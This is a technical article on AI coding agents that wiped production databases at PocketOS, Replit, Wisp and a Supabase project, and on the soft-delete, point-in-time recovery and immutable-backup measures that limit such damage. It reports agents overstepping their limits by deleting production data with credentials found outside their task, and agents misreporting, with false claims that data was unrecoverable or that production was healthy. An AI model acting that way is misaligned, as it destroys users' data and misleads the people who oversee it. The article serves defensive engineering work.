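PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate set-up for testing. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane says the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided on its own to fix it by deleting a volume.

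The agent searched for an API token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent used it to delete the volume that held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds. When Crane asked why it had done this, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. Still, a permission check would not have caught such a wrong guess, because the token was valid for both environments.

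The agent deleted PocketOS's volume through Railway's API, which deleted volumes immediately. If it had used the dashboard, PocketOS would have had 48 hours to restore the volume. Even a one-hour window would have been enough, because Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* described the deletion as permanent, but a customer who knew the dashboard could still have assumed that the API worked the same way.

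Railway had seen the problem eleven days earlier. In *Postgres volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) described a database that would not start because two volumes were attached at the same place. The customer tried to fix the conflict by deleting one volume through the API, but deleted the one with the production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made through the dashboard. The post does not mention an agent, and a person could easily have made the same mistake.

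Azure has a similar gap. According to Microsoft, Azure turns on soft delete for stored files when a customer creates a storage account in its web portal, but not when the customer uses PowerShell, a command-line tool. An account that an agent creates from the command line can therefore lack a safeguard that a person using the portal would get, as with the deletion protection flag on RDS.

### Two accounts of the backups

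Crane says that Railway stored the backups in the volume, so they disappeared with it, and that the newest copy PocketOS could recover was three months old. Railway's *Backups* supports part of this, warning that "wiping a volume deletes all backups".

Abdelwahab instead says that the API request set off a cascading delete, which removes an item and the records that depend on it, and that this made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Abdelwahab adds that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for all customers, whether or not they have set up their own. Railway recovered all of PocketOS's data, apparently from these backups.

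The two accounts are mostly compatible. Crane describes the backups that a customer could see and restore, while Abdelwahab also counts copies that only Railway could reach. They differ on whether the ordinary backups still existed. Railway's fix also delayed the deletion of backups, which suggests that the old request had deleted them or would have soon. The purge command in Railway's published workflow, `zfs destroy -r`, removes a volume's snapshots along with the volume.

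The disaster backup was an independent copy, because the customer's token could not delete it. But PocketOS had no way to restore from it, and Crane apparently did not know it existed. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. In the meantime, PocketOS restored the three-month-old backup. On Saturday, drivers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

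Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that Railway took two days to recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April announcement of the recovery. PocketOS seems to have lost almost no data, but few businesses that depend on live bookings would accept an RTO of two days.

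The case also casts doubt on the employee's reply to antjanlaban, which does not mention disaster backups. If Railway kept them for every customer, it may have had a copy of that database too.

### What Railway changed, and the remaining gaps

By 1 May, Railway had extended the 48-hour window to volumes deleted through the API. *Changelog #0288* (2026) says the company did so after the PocketOS deletion, so that "a runaway script or an overeager agent" could not destroy data with a single request. In *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, a Railway employee told document8n that the company was also separating backups from volumes, so that deleting a volume would no longer delete its backups. The employee still recommended an off-site copy of anything important, because a backup kept in the same Railway project would be lost if the project were lost.

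That separation may be incomplete. In December 2026 Railway's documentation still said that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and its Postgres guide says that volume backups do not protect "against deleting the volume itself". Wiping empties a volume but leaves it in place, and a reply to muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, explains that the 48-hour window covers only deleted volumes. An agent that needs an empty database might well wipe the volume instead of deleting it.

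The window also does not cover commands run inside the database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad (2026), a Railway customer, reports losing a company's booking, customer and financial records to a command that deletes a whole group of tables. The customer had read about PocketOS and asked Railway to check its disaster backups. The accepted answer on the forum was that Railway had safeguards for deleted volumes but not for SQL commands, and could not roll back individual queries. A disaster backup from before the command should have contained the tables, and the answer does not explain why Railway couldn't use one. The customer had saved a copy of the database's files and was trying to rebuild the data from the database's log of changes.

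According to Railway, the command in its command-line tool that deletes individual files from a volume now refuses to run for an AI agent. The documentation lists no such restriction for the command that deletes an entire volume, which also accepts an option to skip confirmation. The difference may be deliberate, since customers can restore a deleted volume within 48 hours.

### Deleted volumes that still appear in listings

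Soft delete can make a successful deletion look like a failure. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, Railway customer meirelon describes trying to delete an old volume that no longer belonged to any service. The command-line tool and the API both reported success, but the volume stayed in the list. The customer then attached the volume to a new service and deleted the service, with the same result, and reported a bug. Railway replied that the deletion had worked and the volume was in the 48-hour delay before permanent deletion.

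The customer accepted this and suggested a clearer success message, such as "queued for deletion — retained for 48h", which would have ended the search "at the first attempt instead of the fifth". In August, alfer-svg made the same mistake after trying six approaches, including one through the AI agent in Railway's dashboard (*Detached volume cannot be deleted*, 2026).

An agent could easily draw the same conclusion, because listing the volumes is a sensible way to check whether a deletion worked. If the volume is still listed, the agent may decide the command failed and try something broader, such as deleting the project. In alfer-svg's case, the deleted volume was called postgres-volume-R-MM, and the same project had a live production volume called postgres-volume, which the customer specifically asked Railway not to touch. An agent that kept trying variations of the name might have deleted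 the live volume.

The listing can add to the confusion. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), an anonymous Railway customer quotes an entry that gave a volume's deletion date but still listed its status as "Ready". The customer had accidentally deleted a development database and tried to recover it by attaching the volume to a service. The command reported success, but the files were inaccessible. After the data was gone, Railway explained that a deleted volume is effectively frozen and that the customer should have used the link in the email to administrators.

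egartei5, in *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, had the opposite problem. This customer reattached a deleted volume and got both the database and the website running again, but the purge timer was still counting down. Railway replied that an administrator had to cancel the deletion with the emailed link. An agent that carried out the same repair would see a working website and could report that it had fixed the problem, days before the purge destroyed the database. Deleting and restoring a scratch volume in advance would teach an operator the correct procedure in a few minutes.

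Google Cloud Storage hides soft-deleted buckets and objects from ordinary listings. An agent may then conclude that the data is gone and create a new bucket with the same name. Google can't restore the old bucket until someone removes the new one. Restoring a bucket through the command line or the API brings back an empty bucket, and the objects need a separate restore. An agent that stopped after the first step could wrongly report that the data was lost.

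### Storage costs

Customers usually pay for soft-deleted data until the purge. Google Cloud calculates the cost as the retention period times the amount deleted times the storage price. If a company deletes 100,000 GB a month and the price is $0.02 per GB per month, a seven-day window costs

(7 / 30.4375) × 100,000 × $0.02 = $459.96 a month

where 30.4375 is the average number of days in a month. With a 90-day window the same company would pay about $5,914. Few companies delete that much valuable data. The cost comes mainly from temporary files, and Google recommends keeping those in separate buckets without soft delete. S3 charges its normal rates for every old version, so costs keep growing if nobody ever removes them.

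Google also publishes a command that turns soft delete off for every bucket in a project. An agent told to cut storage costs could find and run it. The bill would fall, and nothing would appear to break until the next accidental deletion.

One practical drawback of delayed deletion is that deleted resources can still count towards a customer's limits, as volumes do on Railway. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer on the free plan could not reinstall a service because the old volume still took up the allowance, and was told that customers could not force the deletion. Another customer, ddsna, hit a ten-volume limit for the same reason. Letting customers purge early would solve this, but an agent blocked by the limit would then have a reason to purge deleted volumes.

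### Legal duties to erase

Privacy laws can require a company to delete data that soft delete would keep. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can in many cases require a company to erase their personal data without undue delay. The company has arguably not erased the data while it can still restore it. It must normally tell people what it has done about their request within a month, or within three months in complex cases.

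A 90-day window is too long to fit within a month, unlike one of 48 hours or seven days. This is harder to correct after a deletion because Google doesn't allow early purging, and a shorter window applies only to later deletions. If an employee deletes a customer's file under a 90-day policy and the company then realises that the law requires faster erasure, it can't speed up the purge, because it needed to change the policy before the file was deleted.

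Soft-delete systems without a timer need more attention because they keep deleted data until something purges it. A plain delete in a versioned S3 bucket erases nothing, and a deleted_at column can leave someone's name and address in the table for years. The company needs a scheduled job that purges old entries, and that job needs a credential that can delete data permanently. An agent that can use the credential or edit the job can bypass the soft delete, so the company should keep both out of the agent's reach.

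## Point-in-time recovery of databases

Railway's 48-hour delay applies to whole volumes, so it does not help when an agent runs DROP TABLE or a careless UPDATE inside a database. Point-in-time recovery (PITR) can undo such commands by restoring the database to a chosen moment, such as the second before the command ran.

### How PostgreSQL logs and replays changes

PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, records every change to its data files in a write-ahead log (WAL). The log exists mainly for crashes. If the power fails, the server restarts and replays the recent entries, which brings the data files back to a consistent state. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* describes how an operator can use the same log to return to an earlier moment:

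1. The operator gives the server a command for archiving the log. The server writes the log in segments of normally 16 MB, and the command copies each full segment to other storage before the server reuses the file.
2. The operator makes a base backup, which is a copy of all the database's files, while the server keeps running. Some files change during the copying, so the base backup is inconsistent on its own, but the replay corrects this.
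3. To recover, the operator stops the server, sets the current files aside, loads the base backup and specifies where the replay should stop.
4. The server replays the archived log up to that point, and the operator checks the data before letting users back in.

The archived log has to be unbroken from the start of the base backup to the stopping point. An export from pg_dump, PostgreSQL's export tool, can't replace the base backup because it lacks the information needed to replay the log. An agent asked to "set up backups" might well write a nightly pg_dump script, which would only allow the database to be restored to the times of those nightly exports.

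The operator can specify the stopping point as a time, a transaction's ID number or a named restore point, which is a label written to the log earlier. The ID would be the most exact, but according to PostgreSQL's documentation, no tool identifies the right one with any accuracy. An operator who creates a named restore point just before risky work, such as letting an agent change a database, doesn't have to work out later when things went wrong.

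After a recovery, the server starts a new timeline, a numbered branch of the log that does not overwrite the old one. In the documentation's example, someone drops a table at 5:15 p.m. on Tuesday, notices at noon on Wednesday and restores the database to 5:14 p.m. on Tuesday. If the company later needs something from Wednesday morning, the old timeline still contains it. An operator who is unsure which moment to restore to can also try several in turn.

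Archiving can fail without any visible sign. When the archive command returns an exit status of zero, PostgreSQL assumes the copy succeeded and reuses the log segment. If a script returns zero even though the copy failed, that part of the log is lost. If the command reports the failure correctly, the server keeps the segments and tries again, and the disk gradually fills up. An agent told to free disk space could then delete the only copies of the latest changes.

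The archive command runs under the same system account as the database server, so an agent that controls this account has the same access as the command. If that account can delete files in the archive storage, the archive is not an independent copy. The agent could also stop archiving by setting the command to an empty string, which does not require a restart.

### Managed recovery in Amazon RDS

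RDS takes the backups and archives the logs for the customer. According to AWS's *Restoring a DB instance to a specified time for Amazon RDS*, RDS uploads the logs to S3 every five minutes, and the customer can restore to any moment within the retention period up to the latest restorable time, which is usually a few minutes behind the present. An operator who notices a bad command within seconds may have to wait for the next upload before restoring to the moment just before the command.

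The restore creates a new database server and leaves the original as it was. If the operator chooses the wrong time, they can delete the new server and try again, and the original still holds everything written after the agent's mistake. But the application stays connected to the damaged database until someone changes the database address it uses. Unless the operator specifies otherwise, the new server also gets default network and configuration settings, so it may reject the application's connections.

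The latest restorable time can also stop advancing. When RDS runs Microsoft SQL Server, this happens for the whole server if someone sets any database on it to offline, emergency or single-user mode. An agent might do this for a short repair and then leave the database in that mode. An alarm on the age of the latest restorable time would reveal the problem before anyone needed a restore.

### A dropped table and a deleted server

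Losing a table leaves different material to recover from than losing a server. When an agent drops a table, the server keeps running and records the DROP in its log. The base backup and archived segments are unaffected, so recovery can stop just before that entry and restore every transaction completed by then.

When an agent deletes the server, the operator can recover only data that had already been copied off the machine. PostgreSQL normally keeps its log inside the same directory as the data, so deleting the disk removes both. Suppose RDS last uploaded a log at 14:00 and an agent deletes the server at 14:03:20 without taking a final snapshot. If RDS kept the automated backups, the operator can restore to about 14:00 and loses a little over three minutes of data. If the deletion request discarded them, as happened at DataTalks.Club, the operator has no log to replay and must restore from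 whatever snapshot remains.

On a self-managed server, the loss can be larger than expected because PostgreSQL archives only completed log segments. A quiet database that generates 4 MB of log an hour takes four hours to fill a 16 MB segment, and all four hours are lost if someone deletes the disk just before the segment is full. The archive_timeout setting makes the server start a new segment after a set time, and a minute or so is reasonable according to the PostgreSQL documentation. Each segment takes up 16 MB even if it is mostly empty, so one a minute adds up to 23 GB a day.

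### Keeping the valid writes made after the mistake

Suppose a shop takes 300 orders an hour. At 14:03:20 an agent deletes every row from the table of customers' loyalty points, and at 16:40 an employee notices. The operator restores the database to its state at 14:03:19 on a new server. The restored copy is missing the roughly 780 orders the shop has taken since the mistake.

The simplest choice is to switch to the restored copy and lose those orders. That may be fine for a test system or a database that nobody wrote to overnight, but this shop has charged 780 customers and would no longer know what to send them.

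The operator could instead switch to the restored copy and add the later orders back by exporting the new rows from the damaged database and loading them into the restored one. The server can't do this by replaying the log without the bad statement, because each entry depends on the earlier ones having taken effect. New orders are easy to find if the table records when each was created, but changes to older orders are harder to identify. Order numbers can also clash. The restored database continues counting from where it was at 14:03:19, so if the shop reopens before the missing orders are back, it will give new orders the same numbers as the missing ones.

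The best choice here is to keep the live database and copy only the loyalty table back from the restored server. PostgreSQL can restore only a whole cluster (all the databases on one server), so the operator has to rebuild everything to retrieve one table, but the shop can stay open in the meantime. The operator then has to merge the restored table with the live one, because overwriting the live table would erase the points customers earned that afternoon. A customer who had 500 points at 14:03 and earned 20 at 15:00 has 500 in the restored table and 20 in the live one, and the correct balance is 520.

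If the destructive statement ran slowly, the operator can restore to a slightly later time, because PostgreSQL selects transactions by when they were committed (permanently saved). If the deletion began at 14:03:20 and committed at 14:04:00, a restore to 14:03:59 leaves it out and keeps 40 more seconds of orders than a restore to just before it began.

### How long a restore takes

The operator can estimate the time from two divisions:

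restore time ≈ database size / copying speed + log volume / replay speed

If the shop's database holds 4 TB and can be copied at 250 MB a second, restoring the last full backup takes about 4.4 hours. The time needed to replay later changes depends on how much the shop has written since that backup.

AWS's *Why does the point-in-time restore of my Amazon RDS DB instance take* includes a server log from a real restore, which gives a rough idea of replay speed. Recovery ran from 13:16:19 to 13:33:16. Judging by the log positions at the start and end, the server replayed about 26 GB in those 17 minutes, or 26 MB a second, including time spent downloading segments. This is one example from 2022, and other databases could be much faster or slower.

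If the shop's last backup was at 02:00 and its database writes 10 GB of log an hour, the server has about 120 GB to replay. At 26 MB a second, this takes another 77 minutes. An operator who starts at 16:40 would have the restored database at about 22:25. More frequent full backups shorten the replay but not the 4.4 hours of copying.

RDS can open a restored database before all its data has arrived. It fetches each block from S3 the first time a query needs it, so queries are slow until most of the data has been copied. AWS suggests reading the important tables in full before using them. An operator who needs only the loyalty table can read just that one, which is another reason to copy back a single table.

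### Faster ways to go back

Some databases keep old versions of their data in the live storage system and can return to them without loading a backup.

| Method | How far back | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora backtrack | Up to 72 hours | Rewinds the whole cluster, and works only with Aurora's MySQL version |
| Copy-on-write branch, as on Neon | Depends on the plan; on Replit, 7 days by default and up to 28 | Usually belongs to the same project as the original |
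| Warehouse time travel | Snowflake: 1 day by default, up to 90; BigQuery: 2 to 7 days | Meant for analytical data, not for running an application |

Backtrack rewinds an Aurora cluster in place. AWS says this takes minutes, whereas an ordinary restore may take hours, and the operator can move forward again afterwards. The shop could pause its application, rewind to 14:03:19, export the loyalty table, return to the present and load the table there. It would have to close during this process, because backtracking disconnects every user and discards unfinished transactions, according to AWS's *Backtracking an Aurora DB cluster*.

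An operator has to choose backtrack when creating the cluster. According to AWS's *Disabling backtracking for an Aurora MySQL DB cluster*, once backtrack is disabled for a cluster, it can't be re-enabled. An agent with permission to modify the cluster could therefore permanently remove this safeguard, perhaps during a cost-cutting task.

A copy-on-write branch is a second database that shares unchanged data with the original and stores only the differences. Creating one takes seconds regardless of the database's size, and it can start from the database's state at a past moment. The operator in the loyalty-points example could open a branch as of 14:03:19, check that it contains the table and copy the rows back to the original database while the shop stays open.

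The coding service Replit, which hosts its customers' databases on Neon, offers a similar read-only view of the past. Replit advises customers to check the time before they restore, because a restore replaces the live data and they can't move forward again. Anyone who needs the later writes should export them first. Replit also warns that changing the database's credentials can make earlier history impossible to view. This matters because changing the credentials is an obvious first reaction to an agent's mistake. Revoking the agent's access is still urgent, so an operator would do better to give the agent a separate credential that can be canceled on its own.

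Time travel in data warehouses, which are databases for analysis, lets a user query a table as it was at an earlier time. In Snowflake, a user can bring back a dropped table with an UNDROP command. The table's owner can reduce its time travel window to zero, so an agent that owns the table can remove this protection. After the window ends, Snowflake keeps the data of ordinary permanent tables for another seven days, but only Snowflake's staff can retrieve it.

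These methods let the operator recover quickly from a mistake inside the database, but none of them provides an independent copy if the agent can delete the cluster, project or account that holds both the data and its history.

### Damage found after the window has closed

PITR restores whatever the database held at the chosen time, including errors. Suppose an agent installs a billing script on 1 March that writes the wrong amount into ten old invoices every night, and an accountant notices on 15 April. RDS keeps automated backups for at most 35 days, so the earliest state the company can restore is from 11 March. By then the script had already damaged about 100 invoices, and every state in the window contains those errors. Backtrack can rewind a database by at most 72 hours, so by 4 March it could no longer have reached a state from before the errors.

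A longer window would only partly solve the problem. If the company switched to a copy from 28 February, it would lose six weeks of valid work. The practical remedy is to restore the old copy beside the live database and compare the invoices one by one. This needs only one copy from before 1 March, so a manual snapshot taken each month and kept for a year would be enough. The comparison is harder if employees have also legitimately corrected some of the same invoices.

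### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a database and wrongly told its user that the data could not be recovered. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using the agent to build an app. According to SaaStr, the agent ignored repeated instructions to make no changes, and Lemkin had not realised that testing and live use shared one database. The deletion removed 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

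According to *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* (Tianzhou, 2026), the agent ran `npm run db:push` at 4:26 a.m., after some queries had returned no results. The command changes a database to match the structure described in the code.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post of 19 July: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Lemkin had reported the deletion on X the day before, so the false answer seems to have delayed recovery by about a day at most. If the retention window had been short, or the user had given up and started again, it could have led to the loss of all the data.

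The Stack found the right answer in Replit's own quick-start guide, which already described a rollback that reverted "any database changes" along with the code. SaaStr attributes the error to the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation, which Replit has since provided. This may well help, but a model can still give a confident wrong answer about something it could have looked up. In remarks carried by Fortune (2025), Lemkin said that, knowing what he knew now, he would have challenged the agent's account of the deletion. The operator should check the provider's console or attempt a restore. Tianzhou recommends learning the recovery procedure before connecting an agent to the database.

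Lemkin's remedy would no longer work for live data. Within days of the incident, Replit announced that it would separate development databases from production ones and keep the agent out of production by default. Its checkpoint rollback now restores the code and the development database but not the production database, which has its own point-in-time recovery. The distinction is easy to miss because Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* still lists "connected databases" among the things a checkpoint captures. A user who remembers the 2025 case could roll back, see the code change and wrongly conclude that the production data was gone.

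### The Supabase database and Prisma's shadow database

In late July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 emptied a live database on Supabase, a PostgreSQL hosting company, with a command meant for comparing database structures. The command belongs to Prisma, a tool that changes a database's structure through a series of files called migrations. To work out what the structure should be, Prisma replays these files in a second, disposable database called the shadow database. Madden (2026), who leads the team behind Prisma's open-source software, explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt.

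The developer had let the agent work on the live database unattended. While repairing the database's structure, the agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the production database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma wiped all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from outdated migrations. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* reproduces the developer's Reddit post, which says this happened within ten minutes of the developer first trying Claude Code.

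The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) lists the losses as nearly 130 entries about software tools, the settings for 21 comparison pages, and the site's users, reviews and likes. The old migrations did not include the tables for blog posts and API keys, so these were not recreated even as empty tables. The agent reported the damage promptly and accepted the blame.

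Backups restored only part of the data. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the rest from other sources and had to refill the site. It was a personal project, so the consequences were limited. Neither account gives the age of the backups or lists what was missing from them. Supabase sells point-in-time recovery as an add-on to its paid plans, but neither account mentions the developer having it. With it, the developer could have restored all 22 tables to just before the command, including the two that the migrations left out.

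The same command had already emptied the database of Wisp, a blogging-software company. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* (10 July 2026) describes how Claude Code picked up production credentials from a file left over from earlier debugging. The agent said beforehand that it would run only read-only checks, and afterwards it reported that production was "completely healthy". Wisp discovered the loss when a returning user was given a new, empty account.

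Wisp's investigation shows how an operator can find the right stopping point for a recovery. The agent's saved transcript put the command at 14:32:39 UTC, which was consistent with the first new user record appearing 72 seconds later, at 14:33:51. The database's statistics recorded almost no deleted rows and marked every table as new, which showed that the tables had been dropped and recreated. Wisp concludes that replaying the log might reverse a mass DELETE but that a DROP requires a backup. PITR handles both cases the same way, by restoring a base backup and stopping the replay before the command.

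The case also shows how later writes complicate a restore. Three users had created new accounts by the time Wisp looked, and restoring the user table would probably bring back their old ones as well. A part of the database that Prisma did not manage had survived with months of data. Rolling back the whole database would have undone recent work there too, so copying back only the damaged tables would have been safer.

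People also make this mistake without an agent's help. Three posts on Railway's forum describe production databases lost through the same Prisma option, and none mentions an agent. In *Production Data Loss — Postgres database wiped (caring-cat)*, yura250292 (2026) reported a loss in May 2026. The customer had set up no backup schedule, and the only backup was made after the accident and was empty. In *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command* (2026), the customer had no backups and asked whether Railway could recover the data from the write-ahead log. The customer in *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake* was on a plan without automatic backups.

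The request to recover from the log came too late to help much. Without archiving, PostgreSQL keeps only a few recent log segments and reuses the rest, and recovery from even a complete log requires a base backup.

Prisma 8, which Madden introduced two days after the Supabase incident, no longer uses a shadow database. It compares two descriptions of the database's structure without connecting to any database. This removes one way for an agent to wipe a database by accident, but there are others. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity says that an agent deleted all the tables in a Supabase database while trying to reset an administrator's password, and that the data had to be recovered by hand. Madden acknowledges that no tool can stop a process that holds the database's credentials from connecting directly and running any command. Prisma therefore plans a service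 that backs up the database immediately before each migration and applies the migration on the customer's behalf, so the agent would never need those credentials.

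## Backups that an agent's credentials cannot delete

Point-in-time recovery doesn't help if an agent deletes the backups and logs along with the database, so a company also needs at least one copy that the agent's credentials can't delete. Immutability and isolation are separate ways to protect that copy. A backup is immutable if the storage service refuses to alter or delete it until a set date. It is isolated if it sits in an account, or with a company, that the agent's credentials don't reach.

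An immutable backup can still become unusable if it isn't isolated from production. Suppose a company keeps locked backups in the same AWS account as its production database, and someone asks an agent with administrator rights to remove unused resources. AWS blocks the agent from deleting the backups, but the agent then schedules their encryption key for deletion because no running service uses it. When the key is deleted a month later, the backups still exist but can no longer be read.

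In the reverse case, another company copies its backups to a second account that the production agent has no credentials for, but doesn't lock them. Months later, an employee gives a different agent access to that account to reduce the storage bill, and it deletes the oldest snapshots. A badly designed copying job can do the same damage without a second agent. If the job makes the second account match the first every night, it will also delete any backup that was deleted from the first.

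Isolation alone makes a copy independent of the production agent. Immutability also protects the copy from everyone who can log in to the backup account, including people and agents who get access later.

### AWS Backup Vault Lock

AWS Backup backs up databases, disks and files on a schedule and stores the backups in containers called vaults. Its Vault Lock feature makes a vault's contents immutable, or "write once, read many" in storage engineers' terms. The consultancy Cohasset Associates assessed the feature for firms subject to US rules on financial records, which helps explain why its stronger setting is so strict.

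While a lock is active, AWS denies every request to delete a backup or change how long the backup is kept. According to AWS, this applies even to the root user, the login with full rights over an account. The lock has two modes, which differ in who can remove it.

In governance mode, any user with sufficient permissions can remove the lock. An agent with an administrator's credentials can therefore remove the lock and then delete the backups, just as it can turn off a database's deletion protection flag and then delete the database. Governance mode still stops an agent that has permission to delete backups but not to change locks.

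In compliance mode, the customer can change or remove the lock only during a grace period of at least 72 hours. After that, neither the customer nor AWS can remove the lock while the vault contains backups, so AWS support cannot make an exception for a persuasive customer or someone using a stolen login. The customer can still delete an empty vault.

The mode depends on whether the request includes the parameter ChangeableForDays, which sets the length of the grace period. Without it, the request creates a governance lock and returns no error, so an agent that writes the set-up script can easily choose the weaker mode by leaving the parameter out. The parameter accepts any value from 3 to 36,500. At the maximum, a user with the right permissions could remove a compliance lock at any time in the next hundred years.

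An operator can tell these cases apart by checking the vault's LockDate field, since AWS shows "Locked: true" for all of them. According to AWS's support guide, a vault in governance mode has no LockDate. If the date is in the future, the grace period is still running and the lock can be removed. Once that date passes, the lock is permanent.

Vault Lock also lets the customer set minimum and maximum retention periods for new backups. Each backup has its own retention period, set when the service creates it, and a backup job fails if its period falls outside these limits. In AWS's example, the limits are 7 and 30 days, so a job with a retention period of 5 or 60 days fails. Backups already in the vault keep their earlier settings.

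The minimum retention period stops an agent from setting new backups to expire after one day. However, the vault does not extend a shorter period to meet the minimum. If an agent cuts retention from seven days to five to save money, and five is below the minimum, the backup jobs fail and the company gets no new backups, so somebody needs to receive an alert when jobs fail.

The maximum retention period limits storage costs. AWS charges nothing for the lock, but the customer pays for storage until each backup expires. After a compliance lock's grace period ends, a backup with its retention set to "Always" stays in the vault permanently, and the customer keeps paying for it. A maximum blocks new backups of this kind but doesn't affect existing ones, so the operator should look for those before the grace period ends.

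### Equivalents on other services

Most large storage services now offer a reversible lock and a permanent one.

| Service | Lock that a privileged user can remove | Permanent lock |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Backup Vault Lock | Governance mode | Compliance mode, after at least 72 hours |
| Amazon EBS snapshot lock | Governance mode | Compliance mode, immediately or after 1 to 72 hours |
| S3 Object Lock | Governance mode | Compliance mode, immediately |
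| Azure Backup vault | Immutability enabled | Immutability enabled and locked |
| Google Cloud Storage | Retention policy | Locked retention policy |

A company that has "turned on immutability" may have stopped at the reversible setting, which does little against an agent with an administrator's rights.

EBS provides virtual disks for AWS's servers, and its lock applies to individual snapshots. According to AWS's *Amazon EBS snapshot lock concepts*, leaving the cooling-off period out of a request for compliance mode makes the lock irreversible immediately, whereas leaving out the grace period in Vault Lock produces the weaker mode. The customer can then lengthen the EBS lock but not shorten it, and the maximum duration is 36,500 days. An agent told to "lock the snapshots" could therefore commit a company to about 100 years of storage charges with one request. Operators should withhold the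 permission to create locks as well as the permission to remove them. AWS suggests testing a configuration in governance mode first.

S3 Object Lock protects individual versions of a stored file, so it works only in buckets with versioning turned on. A plain delete request still adds a delete marker that hides the file from an ordinary listing, so an agent that lists the bucket afterwards may wrongly report that the backup is gone. Object Lock suits database exports and archived PostgreSQL logs. A server can add new log segments to a bucket with a compliance lock, and even an agent that controls the server can't remove the old segments before their locks expire.

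AWS Backup also has a logically air-gapped vault. A physical air gap means a copy has no network connection, like a tape on a shelf. With a logical air gap, the copy is still on a network, but AWS isolates it in an account that AWS runs. These vaults have a compliance lock from the start, and the owner can share a vault with another account and restore the data there. They come closest to offering both properties in one product, although they don't accept every type of backup.

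On Azure, an administrator can reverse a backup vault's immutability setting until someone locks it. Google's locked retention policy covers every object in a bucket, and an administrator can extend the retention period but not reduce it. Locking the policy also places a lien on the project, so no one can delete the project until an administrator removes the lien.

### How a company can still lose a locked backup

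A permanent lock prevents people from deleting a backup early. It doesn't guarantee that the backup will be readable, recent or free of errors when the company needs it.

| Event | Time left to reverse it | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Someone removes the lock during the grace period and deletes the backups | None after the deletion | Keep agents out of the account until the LockDate has passed |
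| Someone closes the AWS account | 90 days | Keep agents away from logins that can close accounts |
| Someone deletes the encryption key | 7 to 30 days on AWS | Keep the key in the backup account |
| Someone disables a machine image | No deadline while the image exists | Deny the permission to disable images |
| Someone stops the backup schedule | Until the last good copy expires | Set an alarm on the age of the newest copy |
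| The good copies expire and only damaged ones remain | None after the expiry | Base retention on the time needed to notice damage |

When a customer closes an account, AWS suspends it for 90 days and keeps the backups. If nobody reopens the account in that time, AWS deletes the contents of the vault despite the lock. Closing the account is also the only way to delete an EBS snapshot with a compliance lock before the lock expires. An agent tidying up resources is unlikely to close a whole account, but companies often group their AWS accounts into an organisation, whose management account can close the others. Backups in a second account are therefore not independent if the agent has the management account's credentials. Users would complain within minutes if a production account were closed, but nobody might try to log in to a closed backup account during the 90 days.

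AWS backs up virtual machines as machine images, and a user can disable an image even if its backup is in a locked vault. The data survives and the user can enable the image again, so the main danger is losing time in an emergency while someone works out why the restore fails. The lock also doesn't stop a user with the right EC2 permissions from sharing a locked EBS snapshot with another account, which could give an outsider a copy of the data. AWS recommends denying the permissions for disabling images, sharing snapshots and moving snapshots to a different class of storage. Its own backup roles need an exception for sharing and moving snapshots, because they copy backups between accounts and move them to cold storage.

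A stopped backup schedule is harder to notice than a deleted backup, because the vault stays locked and looks normal until the last backup in it expires. An agent can also stop backups by accident without changing the schedule. Many companies choose what to back up by tag, a label attached to each resource, so an agent that standardises the tags can leave a database out of future backups.

Slow damage can also go unnoticed until the last good backup has expired. In the earlier example of the faulty billing script, the backup service would have copied the wrong invoices every night while the last correct copy approached its expiry date. A locked vault makes late discovery harder to handle because it prevents operators from lengthening a backup's retention period as well as shortening it. An operator who finds the damage on day 58 of the last good backup's 60-day retention period has two days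 to restore it, copy it elsewhere or place it under a legal hold, a separate AWS Backup function that keeps a backup beyond its normal expiry.

### Encryption keys as a shared dependency

Providers encrypt most backups, and losing the key has the same effect as losing the data. If ten locked copies in five regions depend on one key, whoever can delete that key can make all ten useless. This possibility belongs in *c* in the formula from the opening section.

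Providers delay the deletion of keys for this reason. AWS's key service waits 7 to 30 days, with 30 as the default, and Google's also waits 30 days by default. Azure relies on Key Vault's soft delete, which guarantees a delay only if purge protection is on. An administrator can cancel a deletion on any of these services during the waiting period, but an agent that can schedule a deletion on AWS can also choose the seven-day minimum.

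Whether anyone notices in time depends on what else uses the key. On AWS, a key stops working as soon as someone schedules its deletion. If the live database also uses the key, it will probably fail soon afterwards, and staff will look for the cause. If the key protects only backups, staff get no such warning, because nothing uses the key until the next backup or restore. The operator should send an alert to a person whenever anyone disables a key or schedules its deletion.

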